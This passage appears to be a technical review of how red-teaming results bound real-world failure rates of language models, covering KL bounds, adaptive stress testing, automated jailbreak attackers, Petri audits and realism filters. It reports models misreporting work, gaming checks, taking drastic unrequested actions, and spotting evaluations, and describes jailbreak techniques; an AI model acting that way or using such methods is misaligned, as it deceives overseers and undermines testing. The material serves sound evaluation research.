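The share of offensive replies rose as the penalty weakened, from 13.9 per cent at a weight of 0.4 to 27.7 per cent at 0.35 and 42.3 per cent at 0.3. At the weakest penalty, 78 per cent of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible was an effective way to get an offensive reply.

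None of these percentages estimates a deployment rate. The team used the penalty to stop the attacker from settling on a single question. The reference model had already been trained on questions that caused failures, so an attacker that never diverged from it would still have drawn offensive replies 8.7 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as one without that training.

Later methods kept the penalty but usually measured divergence from a general language model. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard objective as the expected harmfulness of the responses minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL term and adds a limit on gibberish, which a separate classifier detects. The weight λ penalizes divergence but does not cap it, so testers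 have to measure the finished attacker's K before they can draw any conclusions from it.

### What a KL limit proves

If K is known, it gives a lower limit on the failure rate. Suppose that every prompt the attacker writes makes the target model fail, and that the attacker's divergence from D is K nats. Let F be the set of inputs that always fail, and D(F) their total probability in deployment. Then D(F) is at least e^−K, for two reasons:

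1. All the attacker's prompts are in F, so D(F) is at least the sum of D(x) over the prompts that the attacker can write. That sum equals the average of D(x)/Q(x) over prompts drawn from the attacker.
2. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). So ln D(F) is at least the average of ln[D(x)/Q(x)], which is −K.

Since every input in F fails, the deployment rate r is also at least e^−K. The limit falls quickly as K grows, and much more quickly if the attacker succeeds only some of the time:

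| Divergence from D | Lowest possible r if the attacker always succeeds | Lowest possible r if it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 1 in 150 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 (about 5 in 100,000) | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| 16 nats | 1 in 8.9 million | 1 in 320 trillion |
| 30 nats | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 5 × 10^26 |

The last column is so low because K is an average. If half of the attacker's prompts are ordinary, they add almost nothing to K, so the half that cause failures can average nearly 2K. In general, if a share q of the attacker's prompts cause failures, r is at least e^(−(K + h)/q), where h = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

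The bound is most useful between 10 and 30 nats. At 10 nats the result is strong, but testers hardly need it, since about 66,000 random draws would probably have found the failure anyway. At 30 nats, a service could run for decades without a single failure. If an attacker always succeeds at 16 nats, a service with 100 million uses a day will have at least 11 failures a day on average, and finding one by random sampling would take about 27 million draws.

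e^−K is only a lower bound on r, and the true rate can be far higher. A search that finds nothing within 10 nats doesn't show that r is low, because the search may have been poor. The bound equals r only if the attacker's distribution is D restricted to the failing inputs, so that failing prompts have the same relative frequencies as they do among users. If an attacker instead repeats one prompt that makes up a billionth of D, K is about 21 nats, even if a tenth of all inputs fail. A collapse like the one onto "invisible" therefore weakens the evidence about how often failures occur, as well as reducing the variety of the tests.

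Lee, Kim and colleagues address the collapse by training the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to a harmfulness score times a power of the reference model's likelihood. If the score were 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the power were 1, the attacker would sample from the reference distribution restricted to failures, which gives the tightest possible bound. They found the score and the likelihood hard to balance, so they collected the prompts that passed a threshold on both and retrained the attacker on all of them equally. This improved the attacks, but the attacker was no longer trained to match the distribution that gives the tightest bound.

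A more serious problem is that the bound holds for D, but testers measure divergence from a reference model that differs from D. K equals the measured divergence plus the average of ln[reference probability / D(x)] over the attacker's prompts. Small errors in the reference add up over a long prompt. If it overestimates the probability of each token by a tenth, a 200-token prompt looks about 190 million times as probable as it is, an error of 19 nats. With an average error of that size, a measured divergence of 10 nats would mean that K is 29, and the lower limit on r would drop from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 4 trillion. Training also pushes the attacker toward such prompts, because it rewards prompts whose probability the reference overestimates.

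### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation, looks for the most probable way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS.

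In the tests, a simulator flies two aircraft towards each other. At each step, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance, which here means how the pilots steer when they are not following an instruction. A statistical model learned from radar data gives the probability density of each choice. The algorithm looks for the sequence of choices with the highest product of densities among those that end in a near mid-air collision, defined as a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. At each step, it gets the logarithm of the density as a reward. At the end, it gets a bonus if there was a near mid-air collision, or a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if there wasn't. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying densities, so among the sequences that end in a near mid-air collision, the most probable one gets the highest total reward.

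The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The search chose how the pilots would fly, so 18 per cent is not an estimate of how often near-collisions occur. In about six million random encounters from the same model of the airspace, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of 1.7 in 10,000, about a thousand times lower.

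The likelihoods of the paths don't give the rate either. One path to a near-collision had a density of 5.3 × 10^−18, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues call an "unnormalized measure" of how likely it is. Such densities can be used to rank paths, but they aren't probabilities, because a density over quantities like climb rates depends on the units used.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) claim in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that finding the most likely failure "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures", since no other failure is more likely. The bound applies to each failure path separately, not to their combined probability. If the most likely path has a probability of 10^−15 and a trillion other failure paths are equally likely, the system fails once in a thousand runs.

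Even the bound on single paths holds only if the search has found the most likely one. Koren and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck at a local optimum and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. When *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the tree search previously used for aircraft, so the tree search had missed the most likely ones. The aircraft model was also inaccurate. Some of the near-collisions involved a sudden, violent manoeuvre towards the other aircraft. The team thought these were even rarer in reality than in the simulator, which left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful.

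Adaptive stress testing improves on a search that ignores likelihood, since another car can almost always cause a collision by swerving at the last moment. However, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it still tends to find failures that no driver could avoid and to rediscover the same types. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the reward.

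A little evidence suggests that the method can rank systems. In two searches of 2,700 encounters each, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. ACAS X also did better in random simulation, with 17 to 54 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS, depending on the dataset. However, the 28 paths came from only 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22, so the comparison rests on few independent cases.

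### ASTPrompter

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, adapted adaptive stress testing to language models. Their main target was Llama 3.1 8B in its base form, which continues text and has no training as a chat assistant. Each test starts from a harmless Reddit conversation. The attacker adds a passage, the target continues it, and this repeats for three turns. The attacker's reward for a passage is

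α · U(reply) + ζ · U(passage and reply) + γ · ln p(passage | conversation) / length,

where U is the probability of unsafe content according to a classifier called Llama Guard 3, and p is the probability that the target model would have written the passage itself. During training the attacker writes two passages at each turn, the target answers both, and the training algorithm shifts the attacker towards whichever earned more.

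| Source of the attacker's passages | Log perplexity | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts from a toxicity test | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 4.42 | 5.7% |
| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| Untrained model | 3.07 | 2.6% |

These figures come from a single training run. The passages are also fairly natural, and often elicit unsafe replies by turning the conversation to politics, sex or swearing. Raising the weight γ produces more probable passages but fewer unsafe replies, so testers can choose the balance between the two.

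Perplexity is an average per token, so the change from the untrained model, which Hardy and colleagues describe as almost nothing, adds up over a passage. A difference of 0.6 nats per token comes to 12 nats over 20 tokens, which makes a typical attack about 160,000 times less probable than a typical ordinary continuation of that length. The aircraft version of the method counts the full probability of the path, but ASTPrompter divides by length, so it penalizes a long passage of slightly unusual text no more than a short one.

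The likelihood also measures how probable a prompt is as the target model's own writing, not as a user's. This makes some sense for a base model that continues its own text. As a stand-in for D, it seems biased in the wrong direction, because human-written passages had higher perplexity than almost all the machine-written ones. Part of the gap exists because the people were not replying to the Reddit conversations. Even so, a limit on perplexity under the target model would tend to exclude human prompts before machine-written ones.

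### A threshold for ordinary text

A threshold is simpler than a penalty, because a prompt counts only if its perplexity is below a fixed value. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) proposes one as a common rule for comparing jailbreaks. An N-gram model predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it, using only counts from a body of text. The paper uses a bigram model (N = 2), built from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of token b after token a is the number of times b follows a, divided by the number of times a occurs, with a small correction for pairs that never occur.

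The count-based model has advantages over a neural one. It gives a prompt the same score whichever model is under test, it takes little compute, and anyone can see which pair of tokens made a prompt improbable. Boreiko and colleagues calculate perplexity over a moving window of eight tokens, which prevents an attacker from diluting a strange string with ordinary text. If perplexity were instead averaged over a whole prompt of 500 tokens, ten tokens that are each 10 nats harder to predict than usual would raise the average by only 0.2 nats per token.

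The threshold for bigram perplexity was 38,276, which 99.9 per cent of natural text passes. It blocked nearly all the prompts from the two strongest of five published attack methods. Once the attacks were adapted to stay within the threshold, it reduced their success only slightly. Over ten models and 300 harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 89 to 82 per cent for the strongest attack and from 28 to 24 per cent for the next strongest. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, the strongest attack succeeded on 62 per cent of requests whether the constraint used bigram perplexity or the model's own perplexity, but it took about 4.5 times as much computation with the latter.

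A stricter threshold does make attacks less successful, but it also rejects more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold until only 95 per cent of natural text passed, the strongest attack struggled to exceed a 25 per cent success rate on Llama 2 7B. Even the original threshold rejects many legitimate prompts in languages other than English. When the test requests were translated, it rejected 69 per cent of them in Finnish, 38 per cent in French and 29 per cent in German, compared with 0.3 per cent of the English originals. A red team that applied the original threshold would discard much of what Finnish users send and miss any failures those prompts cause.

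Boreiko and colleagues describe the threshold as a check on whether a jailbreak is likely to occur in real text, but it is a very weak check for a claim about frequency. Under a perplexity limit of 38,276, a stretch of eight tokens can pass even if the bigram model gives the last seven a combined probability of 10^−32. The rule removes gibberish but leaves nearly all of D, along with a vast number of prompts that nobody will ever send. The high success rates among the prompts that pass are therefore no evidence that ordinary users will see the failure.

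### Why the likelihood of one prompt is a poor measure

Perplexity limits and most-likely-path searches score prompts one at a time, but the likelihood of one failing prompt is weak evidence of the failure rate. Likelihood also depends heavily on length and wording. Lee, Kim and colleagues describe three grammatical requests that were about equally effective. A ten-word request scored −26 on their scaled log-likelihood, while two longer, more awkward ones scored −83 and −88.

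Roger uses timestamps to illustrate the problem. The transcript of an AI agent at work may contain many timestamps recorded to the millisecond. The milliseconds in each have 1,000 possible values, so those in ten independent timestamps have 10^30 possible combinations, all about equally likely. Any particular transcript is therefore extremely improbable, even if the task is routine, and a strict minimum likelihood would exclude most of an agent's real inputs.

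A loose limit has the opposite problem, because it could let a searcher vary the milliseconds in a prompt's timestamps until some combination made the model misbehave. All combinations are about equally likely and look equally realistic, so neither a likelihood limit nor a judge of realism would detect the choice. Three timestamps give a billion combinations, enough for 30 bits of selection. Roger says he would not be shocked if carefully chosen timestamps caused very bad behaviour, since tiny changes to images can fool image classifiers. He doesn't report a case, so it is an open question how often language models have this weakness.

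KL divergence handles this example better because it depends on how the attacker chooses the millisecond values. K rises by about 21 nats if the attacker always writes the same three values, but not at all if it draws them at random, as they would appear on real clocks. ASTPrompter's reward includes only the likelihood of the passage, so it would score both attackers the same. Testers lose this advantage of KL divergence when they pick one prompt from the attacker's output and report its likelihood.

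The same problem arises with short, simple prompts. Roger puts the probability of a typical AdvBench request at about 2^−30. Suppose that users send only requests with this probability, which means there are about 1.07 billion possible requests. If only one of them makes the model fail, the chance that it appears in a million uses is about 0.1 per cent. If a tenth of them do, a million uses will produce about 100,000 failures. In both cases, a red team can present a failing request that is typical in wording and likelihood.

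To expect one failure in a million uses, about 1,070 of the roughly one billion typical requests would have to fail. Picking the worst of a million requests applies at most 20 bits of optimisation pressure, but a searcher who can choose freely among all the typical requests can apply 30. The chosen request has the same likelihood however many of those bits the search used. Roger would still allow a contest to find failing prompts with low perplexity, though he considers it less principled than restricting the random seeds.

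## Requiring prompts and scenarios to look real

Testers can require that whatever the search finds read like real use, instead of limiting how improbable a prompt may be. Some instruct the model that writes the tests to sound like a user, and others train it on real messages. They may also add a filter that rejects anything artificial, or a realism judge like the one OpenAI used on its simulated coding sessions.

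### Investigator agents

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains language models to write natural-sounding prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call such a model an investigator. It receives a description of the wanted response, such as a common misconception stated as fact, and writes a single prompt to bring that response about. The main target model was Llama 3.1 8B. For jailbreaks, the training had three stages:

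1. Imitation. The team took user messages from WildChat, recorded the target's response to each, and trained the investigator to work backwards from the response to the message.
2. Preference training. The investigator wrote several prompts for each wanted response, and the training shifted it towards the prompts that made the response more probable.
3. Diversification. The team repeated the second stage while penalising prompts like those from earlier rounds. Without this, the investigator tended to settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence.

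In the tests, the investigator wrote 25 prompts for each wanted response and the team kept the most effective one.

If Q is the investigator's probability of writing a prompt x for a wanted response y, and m is the probability under the target model, the ideal investigator maximises the average of

ln m(y | x) − β₁ · ln Q(x | y) + β₂ · ln m(x).

The first term rewards prompts that work, the second rewards variety, and the third, a likelihood term, rewards fluent text. If both weights are 1, the ideal investigator produces each prompt in proportion to how often it would precede that response in text the target model generates freely. In an experiment on web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. Among equally effective prompts, Q is then proportional to m(x) to the power of one-sixth, so a prompt that is a million times less probable as text is only ten times less likely to be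 chosen.

The investigator succeeded on 42 per cent of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench after imitation alone, and on at least 98 per cent after preference training. In other tests, it got the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to support a common misconception in 85 per cent of cases and to show a described symptom of a mental disorder in 81 per cent. Even the 42 per cent is a poor guide to how often the model would fail in deployment, because the investigator knew which response it had to elicit and had 25 attempts at each.

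The prompts are readable English, but many are not what an ordinary user would write. One successful jailbreak told the target to pretend to be an "evil criminal mastermind" and dictated the first sentence of its answer. To get the target to claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote as a character who had just been bitten. The target continued the story, which a reader might call fiction rather than a false belief.

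### The propensity bound

Preference training works poorly when the behaviour is very rare. If a prompt causes a failure once in a thousand responses, nearly every sample is harmless, so the investigator gets no sign that one prompt is slightly more likely to cause the failure than another. Transluce addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) with a quantity called the propensity bound (PRBO).

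The idea is to sample responses from a second model, the proposal model, which produces the behaviour more readily than the target does. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which reuses the method, explains that each response earns a score for how well it shows the behaviour, plus a correction for how probable it is under the target relative to the proposal. If S(x, y) is the logarithm of the probability that response y counts as a failure, and q is the proposal model's distribution, then

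ln p(x) ≥ the average of S(x, y) + ln m(y | x) − ln q(y | x), over responses y drawn from q.

This follows from Jensen's inequality, which also gave the limit e^−K in the previous section, but here the prompt is fixed and the average is over responses instead of prompts. Suppose every response from the proposal model is a failure, and the target's log-probabilities for these responses are on average 7 nats lower than the proposal's. Then p(x) is at least e^−7, or about 1 in 1,100. The investigator can improve this number gradually even if the target has not yet failed in any direct sample.

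According to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a careers page, the team used the bound to train investigators against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They found that some models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In one case, the investigator wrote as a depressed and anxious user, and Qwen advised the user to cut their skin.

The bound applies only to the prompts the investigator has found, though Chowdhury announced it in June 2025 by asking, "Ever wondered how likely your AI model is to misbehave?" Prompts that cause a failure half the time add one in a million to r only if they make up two in a million of all the prompts users send, and p(x) doesn't measure how often users send them.

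In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) said that Transluce's techniques find situations that might elicit a behaviour but "don't map that on to the likelihood of those situations in the real world". To estimate that likelihood, she pointed to real user data and to simulators, which Transluce was building.

If the investigator's divergence from the deployment distribution D is K nats, then ln r is at least −K plus the average of ln p(x) over the investigator's prompts. The propensity bound gives a lower limit for that average. If K were 16 and every prompt produced a failure half the time, the deployment failure rate r would be at least 1 in 18 million. But a lower limit on r also requires an upper limit on K, and the instruction to write realistic prompts doesn't provide one, because a prompt can look realistic whatever K is.

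### Petri and its realism filter

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) searches over whole scenarios instead of single prompts. In this first version, testers give an auditor model a short seed instruction describing what to test. The auditor then plays the user and invents the setting and the results of any tools the target model calls. It can also roll a conversation back and try a different approach. A judge scores the finished transcript. Tests with 111 seed instructions on 14 target models elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

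Capable models often detect that such a scenario is a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a language model that checks each of the auditor's actions before it reaches the target. If an action seems too implausible, the filter sends it back to the auditor to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions, adding concrete names and background and moving the opportunities for misbehaviour to later, less obvious points in the conversation.

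A seed may test how the target behaves with unusual authority or conflicting goals, so the filter has to leave those conditions in even if they look suspicious. It should remove only avoidable cues, such as a user who behaves strangely or a tool whose results contradict each other. Anthropic admits that the boundary is unclear and that the filter sometimes rejects too much or too little.

On Claude models, the filter alone reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2 per cent, the new seeds alone by 21.7 per cent, and the two together by 47.3 per cent. This measure counts only suspicions that a model states. Misbehaviour stayed at broadly similar levels for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had overlooked the better-hidden opportunities. A model can therefore get a lower misbehaviour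 score because it missed an opportunity to misbehave, and that score doesn't show how it would have acted if it had noticed.

Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out each behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". Suppose 10 of 100 seeds give a model the chance to report its employer to the authorities, and it does so in half of them, a rate of 5 per cent. Adding 100 seeds on other subjects would lower the rate to 2.5 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. A filter that makes every scenario more convincing doesn't fix this problem.

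### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested in 2026 whether more realistic user messages would make an audit harder to recognise as a test. The researchers took the first user messages from WildChat conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of each. They then built generators that turn a description back into a message, by fine-tuning two base models on the pairs and showing a third, Llama 3.1 405B, a long list of examples.

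Claude Opus 4.5 judged realism by trying to pick the real message from a pair with the same description, one real and one generated. It wrongly picked the generated message far more often when it came from any of the three generators than when Haiku was asked to write a realistic one. The generators did worse on 45 coding requests from one researcher's own work, which were unlike most WildChat messages.

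The researchers then gave the Llama 405B generator to Petri as a tool. The auditor described a message, received several versions of it and sent one to the target. The team ran ten audits of up to 30 turns on each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor and Sonnet 4 was the target. For comparison, the team also ran standard Petri, Petri with the realism filter, and Petri with a file of real user messages to imitate.

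Sonnet 4.5 judged realism by comparing each audit with real WildChat conversations and trying to pick out the test. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which it picked wrongly, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The generator raised the win rate from 23 to 47 per cent when the judge saw only the first user message, but did not improve it when the judge saw the whole transcript.

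The judge's written reasoning suggests why. Complaints about unrealistic user behaviour, such as a person in crisis who writes long, tidy paragraphs, fell from 21 to 7 per cent of transcripts. But the judge still often objected that the story developed too neatly, with the user's messages escalating step by step, and that the harmful subject made the conversation look like a safety test.

The judge's two complaints, about neat stories and harmful subjects, need different responses. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it also often cited the harmful subject but rarely a neat story. Neat stories therefore seem to be a real difference between audits and ordinary use, and the researchers suggest working on them first. The judge's suspicion of harmful subjects is at least partly bias, and a filter with the same bias would throw out some of the real conversations in which a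 model's mistakes matter most.

The experiment is small and covers one kind of failure. The comparison set was 25 WildChat conversations that a classifier had picked because the user seemed vulnerable or in an odd situation. The judge was also the same model as the auditor, and its written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answers. Still, the result shows that a test can be unrealistic as a whole even when each part of it is realistic.

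### Making the whole audit more realistic

Later work therefore changed the setting as well as the messages. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to use in testing for reward hacking, which is when a model games the check on its work instead of doing the task. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, while the rate of hacking did not change significantly.

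The newest version, Petri 3.0, separates the auditor from the target so testers can replace either one. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use, such as the coding tool Claude Code. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that this software supplies the system prompt and tools, which the auditor would otherwise have to invent. Petri 3.0 also connects to Bloom, a tool for examining one behaviour in depth. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls it.

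Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested Dish along with a second technique, critique refinement. At each turn, the auditor drafts four possible actions. A copy of the target model criticises each draft twice, the auditor revises it, and the copy then chooses the version that looks most like real use. The realism win rates were:

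| Target model | Standard Petri, 149 seeds | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding seeds | With Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Each target model judged its own audits, so a low figure may mean that the audit was poor or that the judge was good. The same model also criticised and chose the drafts, which probably makes critique refinement look better than it is. Even so, every figure is well below 50 per cent, and the strongest models identify nearly all the tests.

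Another approach starts from a real session instead of imitating one. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) begins its audits with transcripts of harmless public coding sessions. It also describes LURE, a method that replays a real session and adds one request designed to test the model's alignment. Everything before that request may come from D, but the request doesn't, and we don't know how often users would make it.

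### A realistic input can still be one in a billion

A realism judge decides whether a single input or conversation could have come from D. The failure rate r depends on how much of D leads to failure, which the judge can't determine from that one example.

In the previous section's example of a billion equally typical requests, a search can return the same failing request whether it is the only one that fails or one of a hundred million. Users are as likely to send that request as any other, so it is perfectly realistic, and even an ideal judge could only guess when comparing it with another.

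A stricter filter doesn't change this. A filter that passes 95 per cent of real messages still lets the search choose the worst messages from 95 per cent of D. Only a filter that rejected most real messages would narrow the search much, and then the testers would be measuring failures on the small part of D that the filter passed.

Conversations allow even more selection, because the choices multiply with each turn. An auditor could write two equally plausible user messages at each of 15 turns, try both, and keep whichever moves the target closer to a failure. The finished conversation would be one of 32,768 that the auditor could have produced, so the selection amounts to as much as 15 bits. Petri allows this kind of selection because it can roll back a conversation, and choosing the seed adds more.

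Requiring realism would let testers estimate how often failures occur only if the requirement applied to the generator's whole distribution of messages. If no judge, however good, could distinguish the generator's messages from D over any number of samples, the generator's distribution would be D, and the share of its messages that fail would be r. Testers would have to count failures among all the generator's messages without choosing among them, and the judge would have to see many messages together. A judge that sees one at a time won't notice if the generator writes a certain request a thousand times too often, or always sends the same one.

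### What realism is good for

Realism reduces evaluation awareness, which makes p(x) in a test a better guide to p(x) in use. Replayed conversations have an advantage because GPT-5.2 judged them to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. Models spot invented audits much more easily. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which some models voiced suspicion in 17 to 21 per cent of audits. Critique refinement made such statements less common for all four target models, though GPT-5.5 made very few to begin with.

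It is hard to know how much this matters for current models. How often a model says it suspects a test gives a minimum for its awareness, and how well it identifies tests when asked gives something closer to a maximum. The steady rate of reward hacking in the experiment by Kissane and colleagues suggests that suspicion wasn't affecting that behaviour much. Ahlqvist and colleagues likewise think that current models rarely adjust their behaviour to an evaluation, but they expect realism to matter more if that changes.

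Realistic audits also reveal different failures. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 lost points mainly for drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and nobody to turn to. Critique refinement removed those conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the realistic audits. It had refused when the standard audits stated the harm openly, but it often went along with harm that emerged gradually in routine work, even after its own reasoning had identified the problem. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't.

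A developer has good reason to take the second group of failures more seriously. Routine work and gradual requests are common in real use, so a failure that needs only those conditions is more likely to be one of many similar failures than one that needs a fraud, a cover-up and no reachable manager. This argument rests on plausibility, since the study didn't measure how often the same failures occur in deployment.

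Making audits more realistic can also reduce the number of failures found. With a similar amount of compute, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the standard auditor for 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches of the conversation. The worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did, but was far less realistic. Critique refinement also tended to drift away from what the seed was meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic. Only about 9 per cent of GPT-5.5's critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. An audit can become more realistic by dropping the unusual situation it was meant to examine, and testers who then see fewer failures learn little about how the model behaves in that situation.

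## Restricting the search to the random seeds of a simulated user

A realism judge sees the failing prompt a red team presents, but not how many others the team could have presented. Roger's 2025 proposal limits that number. Testers first train a simulator to imitate benign users. The red team may then choose only the simulator's random seed, from as many seeds as there will be inputs in deployment. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this idea. Roger later worked with Kissane and colleagues on audit realism, but they measured realism by win rate.

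### How a seed fixes a prompt

When a simulator writes a message, the sampling software picks the tokens using numbers from a pseudorandom generator. The generator's output looks random but depends entirely on a starting value, called the seed. With a given simulator, seed 17 always produces the same message, and seed 18 produces an unrelated one. These seeds are different from the seed instructions that Anthropic uses in Petri.

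If the model will receive N inputs in deployment, the red team may use only the N messages that the simulator writes from seeds 0 to N − 1. The red team can choose among these messages in any way. For example, it could generate all of them, use a classifier to find those about medication, and send only those to the target model.

Roger assumes that the simulator perfectly captures the distribution of user inputs, an assumption he calls "somewhat unrealistic" but probably fine. Under that assumption, the red team is likely to find a failing seed if and only if the failure is likely to happen in deployment.

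### What a failing seed proves

Roger doesn't calculate how strong this evidence would be, but a simple bound follows from his setup. Suppose the simulator reproduces D exactly, the testers fix a set of m seeds before anyone sees the messages, and the target model writes one response to each message. Each simulated use then fails with probability r, and:

1. The average number of failures in the set is m · r.
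2. The probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the average number of failures, so it is at most m · r.

A search can't find a failure that isn't in the set, so its chance of success is also at most m · r. This bound depends on how many seeds the red team could have chosen, not on how many it tried or how it picked them, so it holds even when an expert adjusts each attempt based on the last.

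Suppose the red team finds a failure among 10,000 seeds. If r were one in a million, a set of that size would contain a failure at most 1 per cent of the time, so finding one is strong evidence against a rate that low. In general, if testers find a failure among m seeds, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that r is at least 0.05/m, which here is one in 200,000.

A full set of N independent seeds has a 1 − (1 − r)^N chance of containing a failure, the same chance as deployment. But the seeds and deployment are separate draws, so one can contain a failure when the other doesn't. If one failure is expected in N uses, each has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and there is a 47 per cent chance that only one of them will. Roger's "if and only if" is reliable only when the expected number of failures is well above or well below one.

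A search that finds no failures proves much less. If the red team tries all m seeds without a failure, r is below about 3/m with 95 per cent confidence, as with any random sample. If it tries only the 500 most promising of 10,000 seeds, some of the other 9,500 may lead to failures that it didn't foresee. The search may well have been better at finding failures than 500 random draws, but this isn't guaranteed.

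### Splitting the seed

Roger thinks searching over whole seeds is too hard. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated messages, so a near miss at seed 17 doesn't help the red team decide where to look next. He proposes using one seed for the first half of the message and another for the second half. For N possible inputs, each half is chosen from √N possibilities, so a million inputs would come from 1,000 openings and 1,000 ways to continue each.

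Suppose one opening in 1,000 is promising, and one in 1,000 continuations of a promising opening causes a failure, so r is one in a million. If the red team can recognise a promising opening, it can read 1,000 openings, pick the one or two that are promising, and try 1,000 continuations of each. That takes a few thousand half-messages instead of a million whole messages.

Splitting doesn't weaken the bound on false alarms. Each of the million combinations is still a message drawn from the simulator's distribution, so the average number of failures is still m · r. The messages are no longer independent because many share an opening, but the bound doesn't require independence.

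However, splitting makes the set more likely to miss a failure. In the example above, the grid contains a failure 47 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a million independent messages. The gap can be much larger. Suppose one opening in 10,000 always leads to a failure. A million independent messages would include 100 failures on average, and almost certainly at least one. A grid with 1,000 openings would also average 100 failures, because all 1,000 continuations of a failing opening fail, but it has only about a 10 per cent chance of including such an opening.

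As Roger says, each split message is still distributed very much like a deployment input, but the set as a whole is not. Testers can reduce this difference by using more openings and fewer continuations. A grid of 100,000 openings by 10 continuations would almost always include a failing opening, but the red team would have to look through 100,000 of them.

### Tuples of seeds and gaps

Roger's general version lets the red team switch seeds anywhere in the text. The red team submits a list of the form (seed, gap, seed, gap, …, seed), which he calls a tuple. The simulator starts from the first seed, writes the number of tokens given by the first gap, switches to the next seed, and so on. The red team can therefore change the seed wherever the text starts to go in an unhelpful direction. The random numbers should depend on the position in the text as well as the seed. Otherwise, a tuple that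 used the same seed twice would repeat random numbers, and its message would no longer be a fair draw.

With no limit on the number of switches, a red team could produce almost any text, so the method must account for them. The bound extends to tuples of any length if testers measure how many bits it takes to write each tuple in a binary code where no tuple's string is the beginning of another's. At most 2^b tuples can then have strings of b bits or fewer, because each tuple's string begins at least one of the 2^b strings of length b, and no two tuples can share one. Each tuple produces a fair draw from the simulator, so the chance that at least one tuple of up to b bits causes a failure is at most 2^b · r.

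| Length of the failing tuple | Tuples at least as short, at most | Rates that would produce such a find at most 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 in 102,000 or lower |
| 13 bits | 8,192 | 1 in 819,000 or lower |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 1 in 105 million or lower |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 1 in 107 billion or lower |

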